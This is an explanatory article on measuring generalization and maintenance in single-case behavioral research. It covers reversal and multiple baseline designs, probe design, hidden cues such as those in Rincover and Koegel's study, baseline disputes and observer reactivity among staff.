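# How generalization and maintenance are measured in single-case behavioral research

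## What do generalization and maintenance mean in a single-case study?

In single-case research, an family of experimental methods, researchers measure the behavior of one person or a few people many times before, during and after a treatment. They compare each participant's behavior under treatment with the same person's behavior without it, whereas a conventional trial compares the averages of two groups. The methods are common in special education, clinical psychology and, above all, applied behavior analysis, which uses principles of learning to change behavior of practical importance. Despite the name, most studies include more than one person. *Single-case design meta-analyses in education and psychology*, a systematic review from 2023, gives an average of about four participants.

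Behavior analysts use "generalization" to mean that a new behavior learned in treatment also occurs somewhere other than where the person learned it. Most of them now use "maintenance" to mean that the behavior lasts after the teaching stops.

### Teaching and measuring a greeting

A child in a residential institution greets nobody, and a therapist wants to teach the child to wave. Stokes, Baer and Jackson (1974) taught four such children in *Programming the Generalization of a Greeting Response in Four Retarded Children* (the title uses the term then current for intellectual disability). The example here follows the outline of their study, but the daily tallies are made up.

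The teaching relies on reinforcement, which means following a behavior with a consequence that makes it more frequent. A sweet is a reinforcer for this child only if waving increases when sweets follow it. The therapist can't reward a wave that never happens, so Stokes and colleagues also used prompting and shaping. The therapist might prompt a wave by lifting the child's hand. The therapist shapes the wave by rewarding a raised forearm at first, then only a raised hand, then only a proper wave.

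The therapist first needs a baseline, a series of measurements taken before training starts. Suppose the therapist walks up to the child ten times a day, and an observer counts the approaches on which the child waves within a few seconds. Over five days the counts are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. From these counts, we would expect the sixth day to look much the same without training. If the counts were already climbing, a further climb during training would be weak evidence that the training worked. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) gives one possible test of whether a baseline is steady: the first two and last two sessions in a block of five lie within 15% of each other, with no trend in the hoped-for direction. The paper adds that no universal rule exists, and a percentage test doesn't suit a child who hardly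 waves at all.

The counts come from direct observation. In *Algumas dimensões atuais da análise do comportamento aplicada*, a Portuguese translation of the 1968 article that set out the program of applied behavior analysis, Baer, Wolf and Risley (2023) held that people's accounts of their own behavior generally do not measure that behavior unless someone can confirm them independently. But an observer who knows that training began on Monday may start to count vague arm movements as waves, so the count rises even though the child is doing nothing new. For this reason, Baer and colleagues held that researchers have not studied the subject's behavior unless they also check the observers.

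The usual check is interobserver agreement. A second person scores the same approaches independently, and the researcher divides the number of agreements by the number of agreements plus disagreements and multiplies by 100. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (Arredulfo, McKeown and Morrison, 2026) used the same formula to check its coding of articles. If two observers record the same thing on 18 of 20 approaches, agreement is 90%. The percentage is misleadingly high when the behavior is rare, because two observers who write "no wave" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if they never agree that a wave occurred.

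Having good observers does not rule out every such error. Baer and colleagues describe a patient who seldom dresses himself in the morning, so an attendant dresses him. The staff introduce a penalty for not being dressed within half an hour of waking, and the patient starts dressing himself. The penalty may have worked, or the patient might always have dressed himself within half an hour if the attendant had waited that long.

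### Showing that training caused the change

Suppose that after a week of training the child waves on nine out of ten approaches. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show that the training caused the change, because something else may have happened that week, such as the arrival of a friendly new roommate. Dallery and colleagues give the example of a program to stop smoking that starts just as the price of cigarettes goes up.

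A reversal design deals with this by taking the treatment away and bringing it back. Researchers write it A-B-A-B, where A stands for baseline conditions and B for treatment:

- In the first A phase the therapist only approaches, and the child waves about once in ten.
- In the first B phase the therapist prompts and rewards, and waving rises to nine in ten.
- In the second A phase the therapist stops prompting and rewarding. If the training was responsible, waving should fall.
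- In the second B phase training resumes, and waving should recover.

The roommate could explain the first rise, but an outside event could explain the whole record only if it started, stopped and started again on the therapist's schedule. The design has three changes of condition. One of the quality standards Dallery and colleagues list is that a study show its effect at three different points in time, with at least about five measurements in each phase.

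Raiff and Dallery paid four teenagers with type 1 diabetes in vouchers for testing their blood glucose as often as recommended. The teenagers averaged 1.7 tests a day during a five-day baseline, 5.7 while they could earn vouchers, and 3.1 in the five days after the vouchers stopped. This is an A-B-A design, which has no second treatment phase. The drop after the vouchers stopped supports the claim that they caused the increase. Testing stayed above baseline, so some of the gain may have lasted without the vouchers, but five days is too short to tell.

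Baer and colleagues saw that a reversal design can defeat itself in applied work. A behavior worth teaching tends to earn rewards that the experimenter never arranged. Other people smile at a child who waves, and wave back. Once that happens the therapist can stop the sweets and the child will go on waving, which is what everybody wanted, and the experimenter has lost the evidence that the sweets did it. (Later researchers turned the same step around and used withdrawal of the training to test whether a change lasts.)

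Their alternative was the multiple baseline design, in which the treatment starts at different times for different people, behaviors or settings and nobody has to take it away again. Here is how it might look with three children, in waves per ten approaches, with training under way in the weeks marked by an asterisk:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First child | 1 | 8* | 9* | 9* |
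| Second child | 0 | 1 | 8* | 9* |
| Third child | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8* |

An event that affected the whole institution in week 2 would have changed all three rows at once. Here, each child's waving stays flat until that child's training begins, then rises. Stokes and colleagues used this design across four children to show that the training worked. However, Dallery and colleagues note that the effect occurs only once in each person, so the researcher may need more people than a reversal design would require. Baer and colleagues leave it to the audience to judge how many baselines or reversals are enough.

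Generalization can weaken the evidence from a multiple baseline across settings. For example, a child might be taught to wave in the therapy room starting in week 2, in the dining hall starting in week 3 and in the playground starting in week 4. If the child begins waving in the dining hall in week 2, this is welcome clinically, but the dining-hall baseline has changed before training began there, and the staggered pattern that would show the training's effect is lost. Reversal designs have a similar problem with maintenance, because they need the behavior change to fade when training is withdrawn. Researchers who want to show generalization and maintenance therefore need measurements beyond the comparison that shows the training was effective.

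### Why generality became an aim of the field

Stokes and colleagues also recorded whether the children waved at more than 20 staff members who had taken no part in the training. Training by one experimenter was usually not enough to make the children wave at these staff. After a second experimenter also trained them, three of the children waved at other staff at high rates, over periods of one to six months. A second trainer was not always necessary, since the fourth child reached similar results after a second round of training by the first experimenter.

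Baer co-wrote both this study and the 1968 article, which had warned of such a result. There, Baer, Wolf and Risley listed seven qualities for judging applied research. It must be applied, behavioral and analytic; it should also be technological (described fully enough to copy), conceptually systematic and effective, and should show some generality. They called a behavior change general if it lasts over time, appears in a range of settings, or spreads to related behaviors. For example, a speech therapy patient's improvement would be general if the patient still spoke clearly after the clinic visits ended, spoke clearly at home and at school, or improved on words the therapist never worked on.

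Their reason was practical, since an application exists to improve behavior that matters in a person's life, and an improvement confined to the clinic does little for that life. They thought it less obvious that researchers should examine generality explicitly and should not expect it to follow automatically from a successful treatment. They also did not count its absence as proof that a treatment had failed. In their example, a child has fifteen ways of annoying his parents. Removing the most common one may leave the other fourteen at full strength, but if the parents treat four more and the last ten then disappear untreated, the technique has still been worthwhile. They concluded that researchers should program generality rather than hope for it or lament its absence.

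The list was very influential, partly because the article also served as a mission statement for the new *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, where authors wanted to publish. Critchfield and Reed (2017), in *The Fuzzy Concept of Applied Behavior Analysis Research*, call the seven qualities the field's de facto gold standard. They object to how this standard works in practice, because many socially important problems never get studied if good research must score highly on all seven qualities at once. The 1968 wording gives their objection some support in the case of generality, which it lists among the things a study "should" have rather than those it "must" have.

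### The definitions

The standard definition of generalization came nine years later from Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer, in their 1977 article "An Implicit Technology of Generalization". They defined it as the occurrence of relevant behavior under different, non-training conditions, where nobody has scheduled the same events as in training. The child's wave at a nurse has therefore generalized if the nurse just walks past, but not if the nurse uses the therapist's sweets and prompts, because the nurse is then training the child again.

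Athabasca University's teaching page *Applied Behavior Analysis* gives an example that includes both further training and generalization. Autistic children learned to answer simple questions at school, where correct answers were rewarded with a few seconds of rocking or similar self-stimulation. At home they could not answer the same questions from their parents. The parents then learned to run the procedure, and the children improved at home too. By the 1977 definition, that improvement is further training. Later the children also answered grandparents and others outside the home, receiving only praise for correct answers, which is generalization.

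Stokes and Baer allowed a claim of generalization even when the new conditions require some extra help, as long as the cost or extent of that help is clearly less than that of the original treatment. If the child needed three weeks of prompts and sweets to wave at the therapist but only one reminder to wave at the nurse, the wave still counts as generalized. This suits a practical field that aims to avoid repeating the whole treatment for each new person. However, the criterion is open to dispute because "clearly less" is not defined numerically, and two studies that both report generalization may have provided very different amounts of help in the new setting.

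The training must also have contributed to the behavior. *Using Video Self-Modelled Social Stories to Teach Social Skills*, a 2010 study of an autistic child called Jesse, reports that he used no scripted greetings in the test settings during baseline, but did greet a grandparent once. If the researchers had observed him with the grandparent only after training, they might have attributed such a greeting to the training.

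Behavior analysts distinguish two kinds of generalization. In stimulus generalization, the trained behavior occurs with new people, settings or materials. For example, a child taught to wave hello to a therapist also waves at a nurse, or at the therapist in the street. In response generalization, untrained behaviors, such as saying "hi" or waving goodbye, change along with the trained one. The two can occur together, as when the child says "hi" to a grandmother at home.

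Authors differ on whether maintenance is a form of generalization. In 1977, Stokes and Baer counted persistence over time as a form of generalization, just as the 1968 article had counted durability as a form of generality. Arredulfo and colleagues observe that Stokes and Baer thereby combined maintenance, stimulus generalization and response generalization into a single outcome, and they treat the three separately. Most recent authors also use "maintenance" only for the persistence of a change after some or all of the training has been withdrawn, but *Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention*, a 2023 case study, still describes it as "generalization across time."

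A separate term for maintenance is useful because generalization and maintenance can each occur without the other. A child may wave at the whole staff on the last day of training but at nobody three months later, or wave at the therapist for years but never at anyone else. Older papers can use "maintain" in a different sense. Stokes and colleagues wrote in 1974 of experimenters who "trained and maintained" the greeting, so maintaining was something the trainer did. Their records of one to six months show that waving at untrained staff can continue for a long time, but they are weaker evidence of maintenance in the modern sense because the trainers may still have been rewarding the wave when they met the children.

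### Whether the finding holds for other people

A child who is trained to wave and then waves at everyone for a year has generalized and maintained the skill. Whether the same training would work for another child is a separate question, about the generality of the finding. The terms are easy to confuse because Baer, Wolf and Risley used "generality" for the spread of a change within one person's life, while Dallery and colleagues use it for how far a result holds across people. Stokes and Baer added to the confusion by listing "subjects" among the conditions across which behavior can generalize, by which they meant something like a roommate who starts waving without being trained.

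A single-case experiment establishes a causal relation only for the person in it, so researchers repeat it to find out whether the result holds more widely. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* (2020) distinguishes direct replication, with more individuals from the same population, from systematic replication, in other settings or populations. For the greeting, a direct replication would train more children in similar institutions, and a systematic one might train children who live at home, or adults. Manolov, Tanious and Fernández‐Castilla (2022) point out in *A proposal for the assessment of replication of effects* that replication also strengthens the case that the treatment caused the change. A second and third child in a multiple baseline design therefore serve both purposes.

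The generality of a finding does not guarantee the generalization of a behavior, or vice versa. For example, a procedure could teach every child who received it, in many institutions, to wave at the therapist, while none of them ever waved at anyone else. The finding would have excellent generality, even though the behavior did not generalize.

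## How is a generalization probe designed?

A generalization probe is a short test of trained behavior under conditions in which it was not trained. If a child has learned to wave at a therapist, a researcher might ask a nurse to approach the child ten times, without prompts or sweets, while an observer counts the waves. The meaning of the count depends on why the researcher chose a nurse, left out the sweets and stopped at ten approaches, who did the counting, and whether anyone ran the same test before training began.

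### What should differ from training?

According to Shawler's *Choosing Wisely*, a post on the Association for Behavior Analysis International blog, the setting, the people, the time of day, the teaching materials and the behavior itself can differ from training. A probe can change one or more of these.

If the nurse tests the child in the playground and the child doesn't wave, the obstacle may be the new adult, the new place, or the two together. Testing the nurse in the therapy room and the therapist in the playground would separate them. But ordinary life rarely changes one thing at a time, and a child who waves at the nurse in the playground has passed a test much closer to the one that matters. A researcher short of time can start with the combined probe and take it apart only if the child fails. (Rincover and Koegel's transfer test, which the next section describes, combined a new adult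 with a new place.)

Separate probes for each kind of change are worthwhile when a failure to generalize would be dangerous. Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessing and programming generalized behavioral reduction across multiple stimulus parameters*, a web summary of a 1994 study by Shore and colleagues, describes five people who injured themselves to escape from work. Self-injury declined after the therapists stopped letting it end the task. They then tested whether it stayed low with new therapists, with new tasks and in new rooms. The results were inconsistent, so the summary recommends probing each of these changes.

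A single probe can also mislead if its setting is unrepresentative. *Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention* describes a study by Boyle and colleagues of a parent who had learned to manage one child's challenging behavior. The parent used the same methods with a sibling at bedtime but not in the other setting studied. If a researcher had probed only one setting, whether they reported generalization would have depended on which one they chose.

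In 1979 Drabman, Hammer and Rosenbaum proposed a way to keep track of such combinations, which they called the generalization map. It sorts an effect by four yes-or-no questions: whether the setting is new, whether the behavior is new, whether the person showing it is someone other than the person treated, and whether treatment has ended. Four such questions give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, one of which is simply the training situation. Five of the other fifteen look like this for the greeting:

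| What the observer sees | New setting | New behavior | New person | Treatment over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The child waves at a nurse in the dining hall | yes | no | no | no |
| The child says "hi" to the therapist in the therapy room | no | yes | no | no |
| An untreated roommate waves at the therapist in the therapy room | no | no | yes | no |
| The child waves at the therapist there a month after training ends | no | no | no | yes |
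| The roommate says "hi" to a nurse in the dining hall a month after training ends | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"New person" here means a new learner, so the nurse counts as part of the setting. The map is useful mainly for showing which cells a study has left empty. A study that tested waving only in the dining hall has filled one cell, which is not enough to support the claim that "the greeting generalized." But the map's yes-or-no answers don't record how much a new condition differs from training. The room next door and a crowded supermarket both count as new settings, though few people would expect a child to do equally well in them.

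### Should the tester reward correct responses?

If a nurse rewards each wave with a sweet during a generalization probe, the nurse is training the child again. By the tenth wave, the child has already been rewarded nine times, so a high score might show only that the child learned quickly from the nurse during the probe.

An experiment with pigeons gives some direct evidence that animals learn from rewarded probes. Behaviorist Book Club summarizes the study, Fields (1985), in which birds learned to peck according to the tilt of a line. Training began with a bright line on a dim background, and the line then became dimmer and the background brighter in steps. The birds had one probe trial halfway through each step. When they earned food on the probes as well, they needed roughly a third fewer steps, so a single rewarded probe per step was enough to affect learning, at least in pigeons on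 this task.

The obvious remedy is to give no reward, but behavior that is no longer rewarded tends to fade, a process behavior analysts call extinction. Suppose a nurse has been told not to react, and a child waves at the nurse on eight of ten opportunities on Monday, five on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. The wave probably generalized well on Monday, and the child then learned that this nurse never responds. The three-day average of 50% would make the skill look half-learned, so the order of the responses is worth reporting along with the total.

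To get around the problem, researchers can keep probes short and space them out, or mix an occasional unrewarded probe trial into a run of rewarded training trials. They can also reward the wave less and less often toward the end of training, so that an unrewarded wave no longer stands out. Or the tester can reward something other than waving, for example by thanking the child for coming along, which keeps the child willing to take part.

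For a greeting, it isn't obvious what "no reward" should mean, because people usually smile back when a child waves at them. A nurse who stares blankly makes the test cleaner but less like what the child will meet in the corridor. Stokes and Baer's definition excludes only the events that the trainer scheduled during teaching. If the trainer used sweets, the nurse may smile, provided that the study reports the smile and the nurse also smiled in the baseline probes.

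Some published probes leave much of the treatment in place. In *Implementation of the Prevent-Teach-Reinforce Model for Elementary School Students* (2024), teachers used a behavior plan with three pupils during one school subject, and the researchers ran probes in another. One pupil, Pete, was disruptive for 18.9 minutes in the baseline probe and for an average of 2.5 minutes in four later ones. But the teachers were using the plan during those later probes, after one feedback session and no further training. The result is good evidence that the teachers carried their new skill into another lesson, but it doesn't show whether Pete would behave better in a lesson where the teacher wasn't using the plan.

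### How many trials, and how hard?

*Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention* notes that there are no specific guidelines for how many generalization probes a study needs. The number varies even within studies. The classroom study gave two pupils one baseline probe each and the third pupil four.

The designer must choose the number of probe sessions and the number of trials in each. With four trials, a child's score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so one chance wave changes it by 25 points. With twenty trials, the same wave changes it by 5. A later section covers how much uncertainty this leaves. More trials measure the response more precisely, but unrewarded trials can also weaken it through extinction, and twenty give extinction twice as long to work as ten. Several short probes on different days are usually better than one long one, and they also keep the result from depending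 on a single day when the child may have been ill.

A low score on a generalization probe is ambiguous if the probe is harder than the training in some way unrelated to the new setting. Behaviorist Book Club's *Effects of criterion-level probing on demonstrating newly acquired discriminative behavior* summarizes a 1983 experiment by Stella and colleagues, who taught people to tell two similar pictures apart and tested them after each round of teaching on trials harder than the ones they had practised. The harder trials could make it look as though people had learned nothing when they had learned a good deal. To find out whether a child can read trained words at home, a researcher should test the child on those words there and save harder words for another probe.

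For tasks with several steps, the scoring format affects the result. For example, a child might be able to do every step of a six-step handwashing task except the second, putting on soap. In a single-opportunity probe, the tester stops at the first error, so the child scores 1 out of 6. In a multiple-opportunity probe, the tester puts the soap on and lets the child continue, so the child scores 5 out of 6. Behaviorist Book Club recommends the multiple-opportunity format because the other can underestimate what a child can do. The single-opportunity format may also be defensible, since a child who stops at the soap does not end up with clean hands. But if a researcher uses one format before training and the other afterward, the score can change by four steps even if the child has learned nothing.

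### Who tests and who scores?

The therapist has to be absent from a probe with a new adult. If the therapist stands in the doorway while the nurse walks past, the child may be waving at the therapist, or waving because the therapist's presence has always meant sweets. The nurse also needs a script, because waving first gives the child something to copy and lingering in front of the child is a prompt. The safest script is the one from the baseline sessions, followed exactly both before and after training.

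Ideally the tester does not know whether the child has been through training yet. This is hard to arrange in a small institution, where people talk to each other. Researchers can more easily blind the scorer, by filming the probes and presenting the films in random order without saying which phase each came from.

In the telepractice study, a mother, Mediha, was learning four strategies for encouraging her autistic son to communicate, and the researchers measured three of them. She filmed herself with her son during everyday routines for 3 to 28 minutes at a time. The researchers used a random number generator to choose three minutes of each film, so nobody could pick the best part. They scored each use of a strategy from 1 to 4 according to how many of its four steps she carried out correctly. One author scored every session, a second independently scored at least a third of the sessions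 in each phase, and they agreed 90.9% of the time. That figure is respectable, but both scorers were running the study and could have shared a bias towards the results they hoped for, which interobserver agreement does not detect.

### When should probes take place?

*Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention* sets a minimum of one probe in each of three phases: baseline, intervention and follow-up. The baseline probe is the most important to include, because researchers need it to measure how much each child improved. In an invented example, two children learn to answer questions from a therapist, and afterward a new adult asks each of them twenty questions. Both answer 14 correctly (70%), so if this is the only probe, they appear to have done equally well. Suppose the same adult had also tested them before training, and the first child got 11 right (55%) while the second got none.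 The first child would then have gained 3 correct answers and the second 14.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First child | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Second child | 0% | 70% | 70 points |

The first child could already give most of the later correct answers before training, and the three extra ones could be due to a good day. The second child's improvement is much harder to explain without the training. The final score still matters because it shows that each child can now answer 70% correctly with the new adult, but it is little help in judging what the training contributed. The change score is also limited, since the first child could not have gained more than 45 points however good the training was.

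Mediha's case shows that high baselines occur in practice. She had learned the strategies with her older son and came back four years later for help with a younger one. When the researchers took a baseline with the younger boy, she was already using the strategies correctly at least 80% of the time, which was their criterion for success. They concluded that she had kept the skills and generalized them to a new child, and that they could not run a second proper experiment because there was no room left to show an effect. If they had measured her only after the new online course, the course would have appeared highly effective.

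Generalization probes during training help show when performance changed. In *The Effect of Bug-in-Ear eCoaching on Pre-Service Teachers’ Implementation* (2025), a coach taught trainee teachers to help autistic children replace problem behavior with a request. The researchers tested generalization in another place, such as the playground at the child's home, once after baseline and again after the training results had stabilized, using baseline procedures both times. This is much better than a single test after training, but two tests can't distinguish a rise in performance there during the first week of coaching from a rise between the tests for some unrelated reason. A series of probes that stays flat until training begins and then climbs is stronger evidence that training caused the change, especially within a multiple baseline design.

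Follow-up generalization probes measure whether a behavior still occurs outside the training conditions. Three months later, the child may still wave at the therapist but no longer wave at nurses. Detecting this change requires a probe with a nurse, run the same way as the earlier ones, because a follow-up in the therapy room wouldn't show it.

### A dispute about starting levels

Leaving out baselines caused a disagreement early in the field's history. Walker and Buckley (1972), in *Programming Generalization and Maintenance of Treatment Effects Across Time and Across Settings*, studied pupils who had spent two months in a token-economy classroom, where good behavior earns tokens that pupils can exchange for rewards. The researchers randomly assigned the pupils to four groups and sent them back to their regular classrooms. Three groups each received a different strategy for two months: the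 researchers enlisted classmates to support the pupil's new behavior ("peer reprogramming"), made the regular classroom more like the token classroom ("equating stimulus conditions"), or trained the regular teacher in managing behavior. The fourth group was a control and got no such help.

This was a comparison of groups and so not a single-case experiment, but the same arithmetic applies to one child's probes. Behaviorist Book Club reproduces an abstract that gives the main results as the share of the appropriate behavior seen under the token economy that each group kept:

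| Condition | Appropriate behavior kept |
| --- | --- |
| Peer reprogramming | 77% |
| Equating stimulus conditions | 74% |
| Teacher training | 69% |
| Control | 67% |

Walker and Buckley found that the first two groups did significantly better than the controls, but the teacher-training group did not. A school reading this would spend its money on interventions involving classmates and classroom conditions instead of teacher training.

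The abstract comes from *Assessing the Effectiveness of Programmed Generalization*, a reply by Cone (1973) published a year later. Cone objected that the analysis did not use the pupils' behavior before the token economy. A hypothetical pupil might behave appropriately 50% of the time before the program, 80% under tokens, and 50% again after returning to the regular class. The program would have had no lasting effect, yet the pupil would have "kept" 50/80, or 63%, of the behavior seen under tokens, only a little less than the control group's 67%. Without baselines, a figure like 67% could reflect a large lasting benefit or almost none.

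Cone suggested two repairs. One is to compare change scores, meaning each pupil's later score minus the baseline score. The other is analysis of covariance, which estimates from the data how strongly baseline scores predict later ones, and then compares the groups as if they had started level. With two groups A and B, the adjusted difference is

(later score of A − later score of B) − *b* × (baseline of A − baseline of B)

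where *b* is the number of points by which later scores rise, within a group, for each extra point at baseline. Comparing change scores amounts to setting *b* to 1, and ignoring baselines amounts to setting it to 0. Here are two more invented groups:

| | Baseline | Under tokens | Later | Share kept | Change from baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 60% | 75% | 10 points |
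| Group B | 40% | 80% | 52% | 65% | 12 points |

A is clearly ahead by share kept, but B leads by 2 points on change scores. If *b* is 0.5, analysis of covariance favors A by 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3 points. So change scores and analysis of covariance can disagree with each other as well as with the original analysis. Knapp and Schafer (2009), in *From Gain Score t to ANCOVA F (and vice versa)*, explain that the two methods test somewhat different hypotheses. Larzelere and Lin (2023), in *Robust and Pseudo-Robust Solutions to Lord's Paradox*, report that the methods often give different and even contradictory results when researchers have not randomly assigned people to groups.

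Walker and Buckley used random assignment, which makes the choice of method less worrying. It evens out starting levels on average, so the two methods should tend to agree, though chance can still leave particular groups unequal. Cone found that problems in the data made it hard to clearly prefer one method, but that either would have led to different conclusions from Walker and Buckley's. This is good reason to distrust their ranking of the strategies, but it does not show that the strategies were useless. Behaviorist Book Club says the gains vanished after adjustment, which goes further than Cone's abstract.

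Walker later worked on a study that also used classmates' behavior as a standard. Behaviorist Book Club's *Use of normative peer data as a standard* describes this 1976 study, in which researchers compared two fourth-grade boys in a special class for disruptive pupils with ordinary classmates as well as with the boys' own baselines. Peer data show how much a child who has improved from baseline still differs from classmates. A child who behaves appropriately 70% of the time may need no further intervention if the rest of the class does so 72% of the time.

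### Replacing daily baselines with occasional tests

Measuring baselines thoroughly can require a lot of testing. In a multiple baseline design across three children, the third child waits while the first two learn. If the wait is three weeks, with ten approaches every weekday, observers record 150 approaches to a child who cannot yet wave. This is tedious for everyone and may do harm, because the child may learn to ignore people who walk up or may pick up the skill from the tests.

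In 1978, Horner and Baer described the multiple-probe technique, which reduces the testing load. The researcher tests everyone once at the start and again whenever one person masters the skill. Just before each person's own training starts, the researcher runs a few baseline sessions in a row to check that the behavior is still absent. The third child in the example might have one session at the start, one after each of the other two children learns to wave, and three immediately before training. That makes six sessions and 60 approaches instead of 150. Columbia University's teaching page *PC – Multiple Probe Graph* explains that the starts are still staggered and that each person has at least one probe before training.

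The same plan works when the three rows are three skills of one child or the steps of a long task. It suits behavior that people are unlikely to pick up unaided between tests. A child who cannot do long division on Monday will almost certainly still be unable to do it on Thursday, so testing on Tuesday and Wednesday adds little. Waving is riskier because a cook could teach it in an afternoon, and widely spaced probes would show that the change had happened but not when.

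Repeated probes can themselves teach the skill they are meant to measure. Behaviorist Book Club reports a study of nine children aged three to six with autism or language delays. The skill was incidental bidirectional naming, in which a child who has only heard someone name an unfamiliar object can both pick it out and say its name. The researchers gave three of the children a long baseline with repeated probes and the other six a short one, and then taught all those who still lacked the skill. Two of the three children with the long baseline acquired it from the probes alone. All six with short baselines showed it after teaching, but given what happened to the other two, some of the six might have acquired it from more probes without teaching.

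## How can hidden cues mislead a generalization probe?

*Setting Generality and Stimulus Control in Autistic Children* (Rincover and Koegel, 1975) examined why some children respond perfectly in a treatment room and not at all outside it. A therapist trained each of ten autistic children to carry out a simple request until the child responded correctly 20 times in a row. A stranger then made the same request ten times outdoors, without rewarding any responses. Six of the children responded correctly to between 30% and 80% of the stranger's requests, and the other four to none.

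A score of zero may have an ordinary explanation, such as fear of the stranger, distraction outdoors, or forgetting what to do. Extinction during the probe is less likely, because these four children never made the response there.

Rincover and Koegel tested another explanation, stimulus control, which means that a behavior depends on the presence of a particular cue. The therapist meant the spoken request to be the cue. But a child in a treatment room also sees the furniture and what the therapist does while speaking, and any of these can become the cue if it is present every time the child is rewarded.

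To find out, they took features of the treatment room outdoors, checked whether the child responded, and removed them again. This is a reversal design that adds and removes a cue instead of a treatment. Each of the four children depended on something incidental, such as a movement of the therapist's hand for John and the release of his own hands for Joey. A therapist who holds a restless child's hands and lets go when it is time to respond unintentionally signals the child on every trial. Horner, Bellamy and Colvin (1984), in *Responding in the Presence of Nontrained Stimuli*, describe the cues in the experiment as furniture or things the trainer did, and say the children responded only when the cue accompanied the request.

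### Why the training record could not show the problem

All four children had met the criterion of 20 correct responses in a row, so by the usual standard they had learned the task. But two hypothetical children could both learn to touch their noses, one by following the therapist's words and the other by following a hand movement the therapist always makes while saying them.

| | Child who follows the words | Child who follows the hand |
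| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment room, words and hand movement | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Outdoors, words only | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Outdoors, words and hand movement | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Outdoors, hand movement only | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two training records are identical, and a stricter criterion would not help. If the therapist required 200 correct responses in a row, both children would still reach that criterion as long as the hand moved on every trial.

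The ordinary probe, which uses only words, separates the children but doesn't explain why the second child fails. Adding the hand movement explains the failure because it shows that this child can touch his nose outdoors. If fear or forgetting were the obstacle, a small gesture should not remove it, and the obstacle should not return when the gesture stops. The last row distinguishes a child who needs the words and the gesture together, who would score zero, from a child who ignores the words, who would score ten.

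Identifying the hidden cue also changes what a therapist should do next. If a child scores zero on the probe, a therapist who hasn't noticed the cue might naturally teach the whole skill again outdoors. The child may learn nothing new if the therapist's hand still moves on every trial. Once the therapist knows that the hand movement is a cue, they can keep the hand still on some trials, or move it on trials when no response is wanted.

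### How much the experiment established

The evidence for the four children is strong because the response occurred when the cue was present and stopped when it was absent. There is weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Even if the ten children had been a random sample of autistic children, four failures in ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

Rincover and Koegel also used a lenient rule that counted one correct response in ten as transfer. No child scored 10% or 20%, so a slightly stricter rule would have produced the same groups. But the rule counts as successes both a child who got 8 out of 10 and a child who fell from 20 correct in a row to 3 out of 10. The researchers tested only the four children who scored zero for hidden cues. The child who scored 30% may have followed the words and lost interest when no rewards came, or may have depended mostly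 on something in the treatment room.

Finding one cue that restores a behavior does not rule out others. A child who responds when the therapist's hand moves might also have responded if the tester had brought out the table. This hardly matters for explaining a failed probe, but a therapist who wants the child to respond to the words alone would have to address both cues.

### When a child passes because the trainer is there

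If the stranger had happened to move a hand the way John's therapist did, John would probably have passed the outdoor test, and nobody would have investigated further. But he would still have failed with a grandmother who didn't make that movement.

The cue most likely to be present in both a child's training and a probe is a member of the research team. Arredulfo and colleagues checked for this in a 2026 review of 55 articles on teaching sharing, helping and similar behavior. Experimenters were present during generalization or maintenance tests in 36 articles (65%) and absent in 18, and one article did not give enough information to tell. The reviewers warn that experimenters often deliver rewards and correct errors during teaching, so their presence may come to control the behavior and inflate the scores.

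The worry is greater for sharing than for many other skills, because a child who gives away half a biscuit has less to eat and may not even be thanked. If an adult who has spent three weeks rewarding the child for sharing is in the room during the probe, the child may be sharing mainly because that adult is there.

However, the 65% figure counts tests in which inflation was possible, and does not show that any scores were inflated. Arredulfo and colleagues counted anyone on the research team as an experimenter, including people who only measured behavior. A student observer whom the child has never met is a much weaker cue than the therapist who gives the child sweets. The count also combines generalization tests with maintenance tests, in which a researcher may have good reason to keep the therapist in the room so that the main change is the passage of time.

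The reviewers did not count as cues any parents, teachers, siblings or classmates who had learned to run the procedure, because these people are likely to be around in ordinary life. This is reasonable, since a cue does no harm if it will be present wherever the child needs the skill. But a child who shares only with the one classmate who has learned to praise sharing could still do well in a test where that classmate is present and the experimenter is not.

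A researcher could check this for a particular child by running the same probe several times, sometimes with the experimenter in the room and sometimes with only a hidden camera. If the child shares on eight of ten opportunities with the experimenter there and seven of ten without, the experimenter's presence makes little difference. If the child shares only once in ten opportunities when the experimenter is away, the child has learned to share mainly when the experimenter is present.

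### What people do when the observer is out of sight

Behavior analysts call a change in behavior caused by observation "reactivity". Brackett, Reid and Green (2007), in *EFFECTS OF REACTIVITY TO OBSERVATIONS ON STAFF PERFORMANCE*, tested for it with two job coaches who habitually completed break activities for the workers they supported. After training the coaches to do this less, the researchers observed them both conspicuously and inconspicuously. Both coaches completed none of the activities when they could see an observer, and most of them when they could not. If the researchers had made only conspicuous observations, the training would have looked like a complete success.

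Brackett and colleagues then taught the coaches to record their own performance, after which the coaches did few of the activities even when the observation was inconspicuous. This suggests that self-recording can extend an improvement to times when nobody seems to be watching, but only two coaches took part. In a master's thesis, *An Evaluation of Staff Reactivity Following Performance Feedback and Self-Monitoring Procedures*, Fuesy (2013) had less success in a group home. Staff received feedback and monitored themselves while carrying out residents' behavior plans, but they improved almost exclusively when the observation was conspicuous.

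Hospitals provide much larger samples. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, a 2018 study, compared how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have, according to open and covert observers. ("Hawthorne effect" is another name for reactivity.) These are some of the results, from about 3,000 pairs of observations:

| | Open observation | Covert observation | Difference in points |
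| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care units | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Wards | 78.1% | 50.3% | 27.8 |
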